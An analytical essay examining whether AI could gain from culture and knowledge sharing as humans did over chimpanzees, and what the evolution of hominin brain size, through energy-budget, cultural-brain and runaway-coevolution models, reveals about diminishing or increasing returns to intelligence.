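### Can anyone gain from culture twice?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) calls the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated. If so, AI cannot surpass us in the way we surpassed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky had already discussed this objection in 2013, in a long series of claims and replies.

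Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. The more of our success we attribute to population size and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. Yudkowsky compares this to a portfolio of shares and bonds that returned 20 percent last year. The more of that return came from the shares, the less can have come from the bonds.

The natural reply is that brains and writing work only in combination. Even if implants let chimpanzees transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. This reply weakens the portfolio comparison more than Yudkowsky points out. Returns on shares and bonds add up, but if people needed both brains and writing, the whole achievement depends on each, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. For AI, the important question is how much a better mind adds when a rich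 culture already exists. We can't learn this by comparing chimpanzees with humans, because chimpanzees lack both the better mind and the rich culture.

A sceptic can accept this and still argue that speech and writing changed how thinking works, by letting ideas accumulate across populations and centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, and nobody can gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1 percent of the way across, because people cannot hand over a complete skill, whereas AIs might copy themselves and share thoughts directly.

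But accumulating the first 1 percent of a society's thinking could matter more than accumulating the other 99. Suppose a society's progress equals its population multiplied by the share of its thinking that accumulates. A hundred million people who accumulate nothing score zero, while a thousand who accumulate 1 percent score 10. If the hundred million also accumulate 1 percent, they score a million, and a thousand minds that accumulate everything score only 1,000. Perfect communication would then not let a small group of AIs overtake humanity. But the example assumes only a thousand AIs. Software is easy to copy, and a million AIs that accumulate everything would match the hundred million people.

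Yudkowsky's last reply in this series is that printing seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing, which would be odd if either of those was the one great threshold. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that communication brings gains only once, but the timing fits poorly. Industrial growth began about three centuries after Gutenberg, and China had printed books for some six centuries before him without industrialising. Other changes must therefore account for part of the gains, so the example has the same difficulty that the objection began with.

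Generality may be another threshold that humans have crossed for good. People can grasp concepts, such as the number thirty-seven, that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a theorem holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so superintelligence is impossible. This resembles a real result about computers: even a very simple one can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this argument less convincing than the one from communication. An immortal person with endless paper could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand the linear algebra that the simulated von Neumann understood.

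Yudkowsky accepts that hominins crossed some thresholds. He doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over one, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent, and he is extremely sceptical that no large thresholds remain. People cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error, but an AI might do all three. He adds that every gain is in a sense one-time, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people kept inventing other things.

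This is a good reason to expect further gains, but it is not evidence about their size. The steam engine had many successors, and most changed the world less than it did. Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains using records of past growth.

### Could unused culture produce a late jump?

Even a one-time gain could cause a takeoff if AI has yet to receive it. *Is there a culture overhang*, an online exchange from 2022, considers whether human culture is a stock of knowledge that AI has not fully used. It first argues that people have shaped culture over many generations to be easy for human minds to learn, pass on and recombine. An AI that learns in a broadly similar way should therefore catch up with human knowledge quickly, then slow down because it would have to make its own discoveries.

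Another contributor, Lukas Gloor, thinks the stock makes a sudden jump more likely, because a small difference in learning potential, or how much a mind can get out of what it reads, would compound into a vast difference in competence. GPT-3 had access to books about biased thinking but did not examine its own thinking for biases. An AI with slightly better judgement might be able to tell good ideas from bad ones across the whole internet, and it could then use the entire stock at once.

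The stock of human knowledge limits such a jump, since an AI that has absorbed all of it has nothing more to gain from it. Gloor also mentions that people may already have used up many of the ideas that give one party a large advantage over others. And language models seem to have extracted more from human text gradually as they improved, rather than all at once.

The predicted slowdown at the edge of human knowledge is also uncertain. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself and passed the human level within days, without studying human games. An AI doesn't need people to teach it in areas where it can check its own results.

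A reader of Pope's argument used the same example to suggest that a different kind of jump could come late. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of 2023 could not keep improving by themselves in a comparable way, so whoever first built one that could might see its abilities rise very fast in many fields at once. Another reader replied that this would simply be a large improvement in algorithms, and that developers would probably find mediocre versions first. This part of the dispute over culture therefore depends on the more general question of whether AI progress is smooth.

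### What culture would be for AI

The simplest way for AI to pass on learning, as culture does for people, is to copy a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Copying takes almost no effort and keeps everything the original learned, whereas a person may need decades of teaching to reach a teacher's level. But a new model with a different design usually can't use the old weights. Developers can instead train it on text the old model produced, which passes on only what appears in that text. A third method is shared memory, notes or files that many AI agents read and add to while they work.

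In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Pope's argument to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Patel said that people seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but took another 50,000 years to build the culture that led to farming, whereas AI gets culture without having to build it, because models can train on the same texts and on one another's outputs. Karpathy partly agreed, saying that language models inherit human culture, but he thought they had none of their own. His examples of what such a culture could include were a giant scratchpad that a model edits as it works and books that models write for other models. He counted the lack of such things among the obstacles to progress.

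Experiments published since then have begun to test this. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on language models live together in an artificial ecology and leave behind artifacts that others can use. When environmental pressure, limits on the agents' own thinking and the shared artifacts reinforced one another, the agents extended earlier artifacts into long lineages and formed norms and institutions. Under other conditions their societies collapsed or stopped accumulating culture, so sharing artifacts doesn't guarantee that a group of agents will develop a lasting culture.

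The agents in *GlossoGen* (2026) invented new languages and taught some of them to newcomers. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but weaker models could learn one they could not construct themselves. This is a small-scale example of Henrich's claim that members of a group can use what they could never have discovered alone. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution, which is a weaker claim than saying that innovations already accumulate over many generations.

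*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) compares AI agents with a physics student, who does not have to rediscover mechanics. It proposes that agents store what they learn in explicit records that other models can read, so the knowledge outlives the model that found it. Each new generation of agents and models would then benefit from it. However, the paper only offers a plan for building such systems and does not measure how fast the knowledge would grow.

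Sources that forecast large effects tend to predict both a single jump and a continuing gain. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), Patel wrote that a central AI could reabsorb what its copies have learned. He called this merging a "step change" in how organisations accumulate knowledge. He also expected AI firms to keep speeding up cultural evolution, because they would have enormous populations and transfer knowledge almost perfectly. He gave the essay only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

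In June, Patel (2025) predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once they can learn on the job. Copies of one model would do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job. Patel thought this could look like an intelligence explosion even if algorithms improved no further. He did not expect a single announcement that on-the-job learning had been solved, because companies have incentives to release their innovations.

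Better transfer of knowledge can remove the ceiling in the table only once, since nobody can pass on more than 100 percent of what they know. After that, knowledge grows only as fast as new discoveries arrive. A company can speed up discovery repeatedly by adding more copies of an AI, but doubling the number of copies probably less than doubles the pace, as with human researchers. Pooling what the copies learn would bring the pace closer to double if it helped them avoid repeating one another's work.

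## What does the growth of the human brain show about returns?

However much of the human advantage comes from culture, hominin brains tripled in size. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against sharply diminishing returns. The tripling does not show that returns increased, because a brain can triple in size even if every added millilitre brings less benefit than the one before.

### Tripling under diminishing returns

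An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Let B be brain volume in millilitres, and suppose that

fitness = a × ln(B) − c × B

The first term is the benefit of a brain of that size, and the second is the burden of feeding it. One extra millilitre adds a/B to the benefit and c to the burden. The gain of a/B halves whenever the brain doubles in size, while c stays the same. A larger brain therefore raises fitness while a/B is greater than c and lowers it once a/B is smaller, so fitness is greatest at B = a/c.

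If a is 450 and c is 1, the best brain is 450 ml, about the size of an *Australopithecus* brain. If a rises to 1,350, the best brain is 1,350 ml, about the size of ours. The best size triples even though returns to size diminish throughout. It also triples if a stays at 450 and c falls to a third, perhaps because cooking makes food easier to digest. Growth therefore shows that benefits rose or costs fell, not that returns increase with size.

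The number a combines a capability return with a fitness return, so a rise in either would enlarge the brain. If a species moved into a niche where the same cleverness brought three times the benefit, its optimal brain size would triple without any improvement in how brain tissue produces thought.

The more sharply returns diminish, the more circumstances must have changed to account for the brain's growth. In the formula above, doubling the brain's size halves the gain from an extra millilitre. The table shows what happens if that gain falls more slowly or more quickly.

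| Fall in marginal benefit when the brain doubles | Rise in benefits relative to costs needed to triple the best size |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 3-fold |
| 75% | 9-fold |
| 94% | 81-fold |

An 81-fold change is hard to believe, so Yudkowsky has good reason to doubt that fitness returns diminished extremely sharply. But we can't tell from brain size alone which of the other rows is closest to the truth.

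Brain size can also stay about the same for a very long time, which increasing returns do not easily explain. If each extra millilitre brought more benefit than the one before and had no greater drawbacks, no intermediate size would be best. The brain would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as the difficulty of childbirth.

### An energy budget for seven species

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models the same trade-off in much more detail. The model follows a population of females whose bodies consist of a brain, ovarian follicles nearly ready to release eggs, and all other tissue. A larger body has a larger energy budget. At each age, genes determine how the body divides the energy available for growth among the three tissues.

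Every tissue also needs energy for upkeep. González-Forero estimates from measurements that a kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year, and a kilogram of ordinary body tissue needs 30. At that rate, a human-sized 1.3 kg brain uses about 407 megajoules a year, or roughly 270 kilocalories a day.

The brain spends part of its energy on learning and remembering skills, and skills help a female to get more energy. She uses them in four kinds of challenge:

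- **Ecological:** she finds or processes food alone.
- **Cooperative:** she does so with a partner.
- **Competition between individuals:** she tries to outwit someone else.
- **Competition between groups:** she and a partner try to outwit another pair.

Skill has diminishing returns in every version of the model. A female's efficiency at getting energy lies between 0 and 1, and the more skilled she already is, the less additional skill raises it. When returns diminish weakly rather than strongly, efficiency levels off more slowly, so further learning stays worthwhile for longer.

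González-Forero changed only the mix of challenges, how strongly returns to skill diminish, and how partners' skills combine. These changes produced adult brain and body sizes close to those of six *Homo* species and, less accurately, *Australopithecus afarensis*. The four smaller-brained species, up to *H. erectus*, evolve under strongly diminishing returns, while *H. heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* evolve under weakly diminishing returns.

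In the model, the brain grows from *Australopithecus* size to ours only if females face more ecological challenges and returns to skill switch from strongly to weakly diminishing. The mix of challenges that best matches *H. sapiens* is 60 percent ecological, 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent competition between groups. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, the mix is 80 percent ecological and 20 percent cooperative. Cooperation makes brains smaller because a female can rely on her partner's skills instead of growing a larger brain herself.

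The run that leads to *H. sapiens* begins with *Australopithecus*-like females. When the conditions change, their adult brains reach about 0.6 kg, close to the size in *H. habilis*, before any gene has changed, because the same genes produce a different body when skills bring in a different amount of energy. Evolution then raises brain mass to about 1.3 kg. If each step lasts 11,500 years, a rough figure for how long a mutation takes to spread, the growth takes about three million years.

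Skill doubles along with the brain, from about 2 to 4 terabytes. The unit comes from an estimate that remembering one terabyte costs 50 megajoules a year. Since half the brain's energy goes to skills, a 1.3 kg brain can maintain

0.5 × 313 × 1.3 / 50 ≈ 4.1 terabytes

and a 0.6 kg brain can maintain about 1.9. Adult skill is thus proportional to brain mass, so the capability return on brain tissue is constant. This follows from the model's assumptions, and the simulations can't test it. Returns diminish only at the next stage, when the female uses her skills to get energy.

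Culture could explain why returns to skill began to diminish more slowly. Someone learning alone may soon run out of useful things to discover, but a member of a knowledgeable group can keep learning from the others. On this account, culture made larger brains worthwhile, much as a higher value of a does in the illustration. But the model doesn't represent culture explicitly, so we can't conclude from it that culture caused the switch.

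### Brains carried along by selection for fertility

In this model, selection acts directly only on follicles, not on brain size or skill, because every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next and her fertility is proportional to the mass of her follicles. The brain grows because mutations that put more energy into it also tend to produce more follicles later in life. A larger brain holds more skills, skills bring in energy, and the extra energy supports more follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection for something else.

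A by-product in this sense can still be useful. Direct selection measures how fitness would change if one trait changed and all the others stayed the same. Total selection also includes the trait's effects on other traits over the rest of the animal's life. Early in the run, total selection favours larger brains because they help females get energy and so reproduce. Yudkowsky's inference that better thinking brought more offspring concerns this total effect, so the absence of direct selection doesn't refute it.

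Direct selection on the brain is also absent only because of how the model defines fitness. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that this result is perhaps trivial in hindsight. If cleverness helped females escape predators, the model would have to make survival depend on skill, and direct selection on skill would then appear.

The model is stronger evidence against the idea that a brain stops growing when a larger one would no longer raise fitness. At the end of the run, slightly smaller brains would raise fitness, but brains do not shrink. More skill would also raise fitness at every age, but skill stops increasing. Genes in the model control how much energy each tissue gets at each age, and cannot change brain size or skill without changing anything else. Evolution stops when no change in this division of energy would raise fitness. A species whose brain has stopped growing might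 therefore still benefit from better thinking, and one whose brain is growing might already have passed the size that would be best if brain size could change by itself.

### What the simulations get right and wrong

The model's close match to adult brain and body sizes is less impressive than it looks. Twelve of its parameters, including the energy needed to maintain brain and body tissue, come from measurements. The modellers tuned five others by hand, including those for returns to learning, until simulated growth during childhood roughly fitted the data. They then searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced each species' adult brain and body sizes, adjusting three numbers per species to match only two measurements.

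The timing of the switch in returns is better evidence, because nobody chose it to fit the archaeological record. Weakly diminishing returns first appear with *H. heidelbergensis*. Complex stone tools, control of fire and woodworking suggest that cumulative culture also began around that time.

In their 2025 comparison with fossils, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also found several mismatches:

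- Simulated *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach full brain size about 1.1 million years after a start at *H. habilis* size, which is much too soon.
- The simulated brain of *H. habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles near the right size. The fossils range from about 500 to 800 ml.
- Children have spurts of brain growth that do not appear in averaged data from living children.
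- Early hominins obtain most of their food cooperatively. This seems to conflict with what researchers see in chimpanzees, whose cooperative hunting varies a good deal from place to place.

The result also depends on where evolution starts. If the ancestors have small bodies, the conditions that produce *H. sapiens* can instead make the brain shrink to nothing. González-Forero concludes that the model offers a possible explanation for human brain size but hasn't established why it actually evolved. The model still supports the illustration's main point, because a human-sized brain evolves at realistic energy costs even though returns to skill diminish throughout.

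### How strong did selection have to be?

In an earlier study, published in 2016, Mark Grabowski calculated the selection needed to turn *A. afarensis* into *H. sapiens*. He concluded that selection for larger brains had driven the growth of both brains and bodies, partly because some of the same genes affect both. González-Forero points out that this analysis assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that the genetic link between brain and body size stayed constant. If selection for fertility also enlarged the brain, it would look like selection for brain size in such an analysis.

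Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, ask whether brains grew too fast for chance to explain. They calculated how far brain size would typically drift in 74,000 generations without selection. The actual growth was 3.4 standard deviations from the change expected by chance under one set of assumptions and 2.1 under another. Selection was therefore probably involved, though Roseman and Auerbach see no way to test whether it favoured brain size itself or something related to it.

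But selection could have been very weak. Roseman and Auerbach measure its strength on a scale where 1 means that a 1 percent larger brain brings 1 percent more offspring. Growth at the observed rate over 40,000 generations needed a strength of only about 0.01. At that strength, an individual with a brain 10 percent larger than average would have had 0.1 percent more offspring. This estimate of strength is probably too high, because their method counts temporary reversals as change. In wild animals, the average strength of selection on body size and shape is about 0.3 from one generation to the next.

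Yudkowsky inferred a minimum fitness return from the fact that slightly favourable mutations rarely spread. His calculation follows one new mutation at a time, but brain size depends on many genes that already vary, so selection can raise the average by making many slightly favourable variants a little more common. This weakens his argument for a minimum, though it may still apply to changes in brain organisation that depended on a few rare mutations.

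Any fitness return on brain size can be hard to detect in a living species. In *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness*, Colby, Kimock and Higham (2021) measured 542 skulls of rhesus macaques from Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. Genetic differences accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in brain volume. But monkeys with larger brains neither lived longer nor had more surviving offspring.

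One explanation is that these monkeys' brains are already close to the best size. Near that size, benefits and costs almost cancel. In the illustration with a at 450, a brain 10 percent above the best size adds 42.9 units of benefit and 45 units of cost. Colby and colleagues could also have missed a real effect, since they had reproductive data for only 177 females and 34 males. Roseman and Auerbach think conventional studies would probably miss selection as weak as their long-term estimate. Colby and colleagues also cite research on red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, where females with larger brains lived longer and had more offspring, but males with larger brains did not.

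### Steps and slopes in the fossil record

In the illustration, the best brain size changes whenever the benefits or drawbacks change, so brains may grow in bursts separated by long pauses. Roseman and Auerbach favour a similar account, in which hominins evolved towards a best size that kept changing rather than a distant, fixed one.

The fossils fit this reasonably well. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies with measurements of 233 specimens. Grouping them into intervals of 100,000 years gave four phases:

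| Period | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 million years ago | Little net change |
| 2.0–1.5 million years ago | Growth |
| 1.5–0.7 million years ago | Little net change |
| 700,000–10,000 years ago | Growth |

A slight decline followed. The boundaries between the phases are blurred, and Gingerich found no simple explanation for them in the climate, the evolution of other animals or hominin behaviour.

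The pattern also depends on how one groups the fossils. Without grouping, periods of little change dominate. Grouping them into 200,000-year intervals makes the two pauses look like random drift. A single line fitted to all the fossils shows steady growth of about 52 percent per million years. The same fossils can therefore be used to argue for either smooth progress or jumps.

Researchers also dispute whether brains grew within species or large-brained species replaced small-brained ones. If species replaced one another, the trend would be poor evidence that larger brains helped individuals to reproduce. Tattersall sees repeated periods of stasis, both within regions and across the Old World, and argues that social or other processes within species should have produced smoother growth.

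Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 specimens and reached the opposite conclusion. Many fossils have uncertain dates, body weights or species labels, so they ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each paired with a different plausible family tree. After allowing for body mass, they found that brains grew over time within species, with no separate trend from earlier species to later ones. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite an earlier analysis by Du and colleagues that attributed 64 to 88 percent of the growth to change within lineages, depending on how many species researchers recognise. Most of the quantitative evidence therefore favours growth within species.

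Püschel and colleagues also found that the growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) likewise found that a model with accelerating brain growth relative to body size fitted the hominin record better than one with steady growth.

On a coarse timescale, absolute brain size grew at a roughly steady percentage rate, so its growth in millilitres accelerated. Gingerich's single line rises from about 375 ml to 570 ml in its first million years and from about 930 ml to 1,410 ml in its last. Both gains are 52 percent, but the second is about two and a half times as large in millilitres. Growth relative to body size also accelerated. On a finer timescale, growth paused for long periods, and it seems to have stopped or reversed by about 10,000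 years ago.

These curves don't show whether returns increased or diminished, because fossils don't record how strong selection was or how much ability it produced. Better food or more useful culture could have made brain growth accelerate even if returns diminished. Püschel and colleagues note that their result fits a feedback loop between brains and sociality, culture, technology or language, but it doesn't identify one.

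The trend also lasted unusually long. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite Gene Hunt's survey of 251 series of fossil measurements from many lineages, in which sustained change in one direction best described only 5 percent of the series. More sensitive methods raise the figure to 13 percent. Something must have kept raising the best brain size, on and off, for about two million years, and increasing returns to size are only one possible explanation.

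### Brains that stayed small or shrank

Some late hominins had small brains. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives a brain volume of about 430 ml for *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, a South African species that lived at the same time as Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml. Gingerich left both species out of the analysis because they are far from the main trend. Püschel and colleagues included them and found that treating them separately made no substantial difference.

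*H. floresiensis* may have evolved from a species with a brain twice as large. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* (2015) argues, based on its teeth, that it descended from early *H. erectus* on Java or a close relative. Other researchers think it more closely resembles earlier African hominins. If it descended from them, its brain may have stayed small.

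In the illustration, the best brain size would halve if c doubled, as it might on a small island where food is scarce. Returns to brain size would not have changed, and brain tissue need not have become worse at thinking. The small-brained species are therefore evidence that larger brains were not always a net benefit, but they don't show that hominins had reached a limit on intelligence.

The apparent decline in brain size of about 11 percent since the late Pleistocene raises the same problem. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021) reports that brains shrank more than expected from the reduction in body size. But Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski argued in 2022 that the data show no recent decline. González-Forero's model produces a decline of only about 20 g, about 180,000 years ago.

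If the decline is real, an 11 percent fall in the benefits of a large brain relative to its costs would be enough to produce it in the illustration. The benefits might have fallen because people in settled societies could rely more on one another's skills. Cooperation also makes brains smaller in González-Forero's model. Individual brains would then have shrunk while the group's abilities grew, so the decline is weak evidence that the cognitive return on brain size had levelled off.

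### Does brain volume measure ability?

Inferring capability returns from brain growth requires some link between brain volume and ability. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give two reasons to expect such a link. Species with larger brains tend to have more neurons, and artificial neural networks of a given design perform better with more parameters. But the comparison with artificial networks assumes that the design stays the same, and hominin brains probably changed in organisation as well as size.

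Elephants show why the location of neurons matters. An elephant's brain is much heavier than ours. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human total. Almost 98 percent were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which is more closely involved in reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans.

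Counting only cortical neurons puts people well ahead of elephants, but it doesn't work for every species. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. That is more than twice the human number, but few people would conclude that the whale is more than twice as intelligent. Neuron counts are a better guide within primates, whose brains have a similar layout and whose neuron numbers rise roughly in proportion to brain size. Hominins therefore probably had about three times as many neurons after their brains tripled in size, but we can't infer from this how much better they could think.

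Stone tools give some independent evidence of ability, although they also depend on culture. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the number of steps in making a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. That number therefore changed little during the first phase of growth that Gingerich identifies. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose sharply between the earliest tools and the Middle Palaeolithic, but little afterwards. The greatest distance over which stone travelled from its source increased about a hundredfold. Whether ability sped up or levelled off depends on the measure chosen.

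Some advances also came before the brain grew much. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* (2014) gives tool use as an example and discusses the possibility that early hominin brains were reorganised before they expanded. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) points out that culture and technology advanced in the last 10,000 years while the average brain apparently shrank. Achievements are therefore an unreliable measure of what larger brains contributed.

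Among living people, brain size is only weakly linked to ability. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from 88 studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Differences in volume would account for about 6 percent of the variation in scores, and some of that may be due to influences that affect both, such as childhood nutrition. But living people's brains vary too little in size to show what tripling the brain would do. The standard deviation is about 10 percent, and a tripling equals about eleven standard deviations on the proportional scale that Gingerich uses.

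## When do brains run away in evolutionary models?

A large brain may be more useful to an animal whose neighbours also have large brains. The animal can learn more from such neighbours because they know more, and they are also harder to outwit. Each increase in average brain size then strengthens selection for a further increase. Biologists have modelled this feedback to find out when it makes brains grow much larger and when it fades.

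### Feedback below and above the threshold

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the strength of the feedback matters. In the earlier illustration, an animal's fitness was a × ln(B) − c × B, and its best brain size was a/c. Now suppose that a rises with the population's average brain, in proportion to that average raised to the power θ (theta). If brains reach their best size in each round of evolution, then

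next average = m × (average)^θ

Here m stands for everything else that affects the best brain size, such as the food supply. A population starts with an average brain size of 1 and an m of 1, so its average stays at 1. Then food becomes plentiful and m doubles.

| θ | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
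| 0.8 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.7 | 27 | 279 | no limit |

When θ is below 1, brains settle at a size of m^(1/(1 − θ)), so feedback increases their growth but doesn't make it endless. At θ = 0.5, doubling m quadruples the final size, so a modest change in diet could account for a tripled brain without a runaway.

Above θ = 1, the outcome depends on the population's starting average. With θ at 1.5 and m at 0.8, the threshold is about 1.56. An average that starts at 1.5 falls to 0.15 after ten rounds, while one that starts at 1.6 rises to 6.1. Two nearly identical species could therefore end up with very different brains, which is one possible explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

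Nothing in the equation stops a runaway, but a burden that grows faster than brain size can. If the burden grew with the square of brain size, the best size would depend on the square root of the benefit. A θ of 1.5 would then have the same effect as a θ of 0.75, and brains would settle at a stable size.

Each animal in the illustration faces diminishing returns to brain size, because the benefit is always logarithmic in its brain size. A runaway can therefore occur without increasing returns to size, but it requires the benefit of brains to rise fast enough as the neighbours' brains grow. The exponent θ resembles the growth exponent in the equations for AI, but here larger brains change what selection rewards rather than helping anyone design the next brain.

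### Knowledge that pays for larger brains

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, treat the brain as a store of useful knowledge. They assume that a larger brain is a greater burden on its owner but can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps the owner survive or reproduce. Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years.

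In the model, individuals inherit a brain size and three tendencies: to learn from others instead of alone, to learn from adults other than the parent, and to pick knowledgeable teachers. They do not inherit knowledge. A young individual learns from its parent or by trial and error, and may learn more in a second round. Some individuals then move to another group, and each one either dies or survives to breed. Groups whose members know more can support more members.

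In the model, the risk of dying rises with the square of brain size. For an individual with no knowledge, it is 1 percent at size 10, 25 percent at size 50 and 100 percent at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk, but the most an individual can know is proportional to brain size. The model therefore assumes a constant capability return on brain tissue, as González-Forero's does, and can't test that assumption.

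Most simulated species come to rely on learning alone. Under narrow conditions, brains, knowledge, group size and social learning instead drive one another upward, which Muthukrishna and colleagues call a take-off. They count culture as cumulative if someone with an average brain would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. Four conditions favour this:

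- **Accurate copying.** If the first generation learns socially, learners must typically retain more than about 85 percent of what their teachers know. If it learns alone, which is more realistic, the figure is close to 100 percent.
- **A small reproductive advantage for the knowledgeable.** Cumulative culture is most common when this advantage is slight. When it is large, selection favours big-brained animals that learn alone. Such populations lose the variation they would need to switch to social learning, and they often die out.
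- **Ancestors who were fairly good at learning alone.** Somebody has to discover the knowledge that others copy. But if learning alone works too well, copying adds little.
- **An environment that rewards knowledge.** What an animal learns has to improve its survival enough to pay for the brain that holds it.

Copying is useless until others know something worth copying. Even in simulations that begin with social learners, solitary learners soon take over, and social learning spreads again only after the solitary learners have built up some knowledge. Brains shrink as social learning returns, because copying a discovery requires a smaller brain than making it, and later they grow again. A species that lost its knowledge or its accuracy in copying would evolve back towards smaller brains.

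The model requires nearly perfect copying partly because of how it sets up the competition between social and solitary learning. An individual inclined to learn socially may learn nothing in the second round, while a solitary learner always gets another try. Copying accuracy also stays fixed during each run, so the simulation shows what accurate copying can lead to but not how a species acquires it.

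### A runaway that goes into reverse

Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, model competition among the things people learn. Individuals in the model learn separate skills, or memes, each of which takes up memory. Hunting skills increase the share of food that a group wins in competition with other groups, tricks increase one member's share within the group, and useless memes waste effort. More memory requires a larger brain, and parents need more food to raise a larger-brained child.

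Memory starts at zero. Mutations keep adding a little, but selection removes most of it because there is nothing to remember. Eventually someone invents a useful trick that is small enough for an existing memory to hold. The trick spreads, memory becomes valuable, and individuals with more memory can learn further tricks. Useless memes can't start this process, though some spread once it is under way.

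Brain growth stops because individuals grow old before they can fill a larger memory. The penalty for extra memory rises linearly with its size, while the benefit rises more and more slowly. Without competition between groups, the average individual ends up knowing only about 4 percent of what the population knows. When Markov and Markov doubled the life span, individuals knew 36 or 37 memes instead of 16 or 17, and the runaway became much stronger.

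Brains then shrink somewhat, while the total effect of the tricks people know keeps rising. Small memes spread more easily than large ones, because some people always have a little free memory but not a lot. As small memes take over, a large memory takes even longer to fill and brings less benefit. The model therefore offers another possible reason for the apparent recent decline in human brain size.

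Brains grow much larger if the ability to learn works equally well for simple and complicated memes but requires brain tissue that is a burden on the organism. Markov and Markov suggest that language is such an ability. It would weaken the advantage of simple memes, so large memories would remain useful.

We can learn little about real hominins from the simulation's timing, because the modellers chose fast mutation and powerful memes so that it would settle within 70,000 years. Human culture also sped up, whereas the simulated culture develops more and more slowly, probably because its memes can't build on earlier ones.

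### Competition with rivals

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, had earlier simulated males who learn social strategies and use them to compete for mates. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold. Each ability reduces his chance of surviving to adulthood, and neither helps without the other. He also needs someone to learn from. The simulations, with populations of 50 to 150, go through three phases:

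| Phase | Typical length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 5,000–25,000 generations | Both abilities stay near zero until mutations for both survive together long enough to be useful |
| Cognitive explosion | 5,000–10,000 generations | Learning ability, capacity and the number of strategies rise together |
| Saturation | Until the run ends | Growth stops |

At 25 years per generation, the explosion takes about 125,000 to 250,000 years. Hominin brains grew over roughly two million years, with a long pause, so a single explosion is too short to explain the whole record. Several explosions could have followed one another, or conditions could have changed gradually.

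Gavrilets and Vose attribute saturation to the costs of a large brain, but this explanation fits only learning ability well, not capacity. Learning ability settles at an intermediate level, where a further gain in mating success would no longer make up for lower survival. Capacity climbs to about the highest value the program permits. In one set of runs, they gave a male who won every contest access to 5 females instead of 20, and average capacity fell only from 57 to 47.5, out of a possible 64.

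The outcome of a contest in the model depends on the difference between the two males' scores. A male who leads by one point has the same chance of winning whether the scores are 2 to 1 or 102 to 101, even though in the second case he is only 1 percent better than his rival. In an arms race, each further point can therefore keep bringing the same benefit, however able everyone becomes. Once rivals catch up, the advantage disappears and it becomes worth gaining another point.

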